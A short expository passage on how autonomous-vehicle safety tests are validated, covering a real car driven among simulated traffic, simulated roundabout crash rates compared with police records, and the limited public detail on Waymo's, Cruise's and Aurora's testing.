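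Feng and colleagues made their tests more realistic by combining a real car with virtual traffic. A Lincoln sedan drove on two test tracks while its software received the positions of simulated vehicles as if they were on the track. The car's brakes, steering and tyres were real, but it could hit a simulated vehicle without damage. Using a real car removes some errors in the simulated physics. The setup doesn't test whether the car would have detected the other vehicles, or whether real drivers would have behaved as the simulated ones did.

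Simulated traffic can be checked against accident records. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), simulated human drivers at a roundabout crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. The types and severity of the crashes also matched well. But the check required five years of police reports, so the simulator still depended on data from real crashes. The result covers only human drivers at one location and doesn't show how they would respond to a driverless car that behaves unusually.

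The most direct test would be to predict a particular car's crash rate in simulation and compare it with the car's record on the road. Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would be enough to check the prediction to within about 15%. Outsiders can't make this comparison without the car's software and details of how the company tests it. Liu and colleagues reviewed what Waymo, Cruise and Aurora have published about their safety processes and found that the details of their tests are still largely unavailable.
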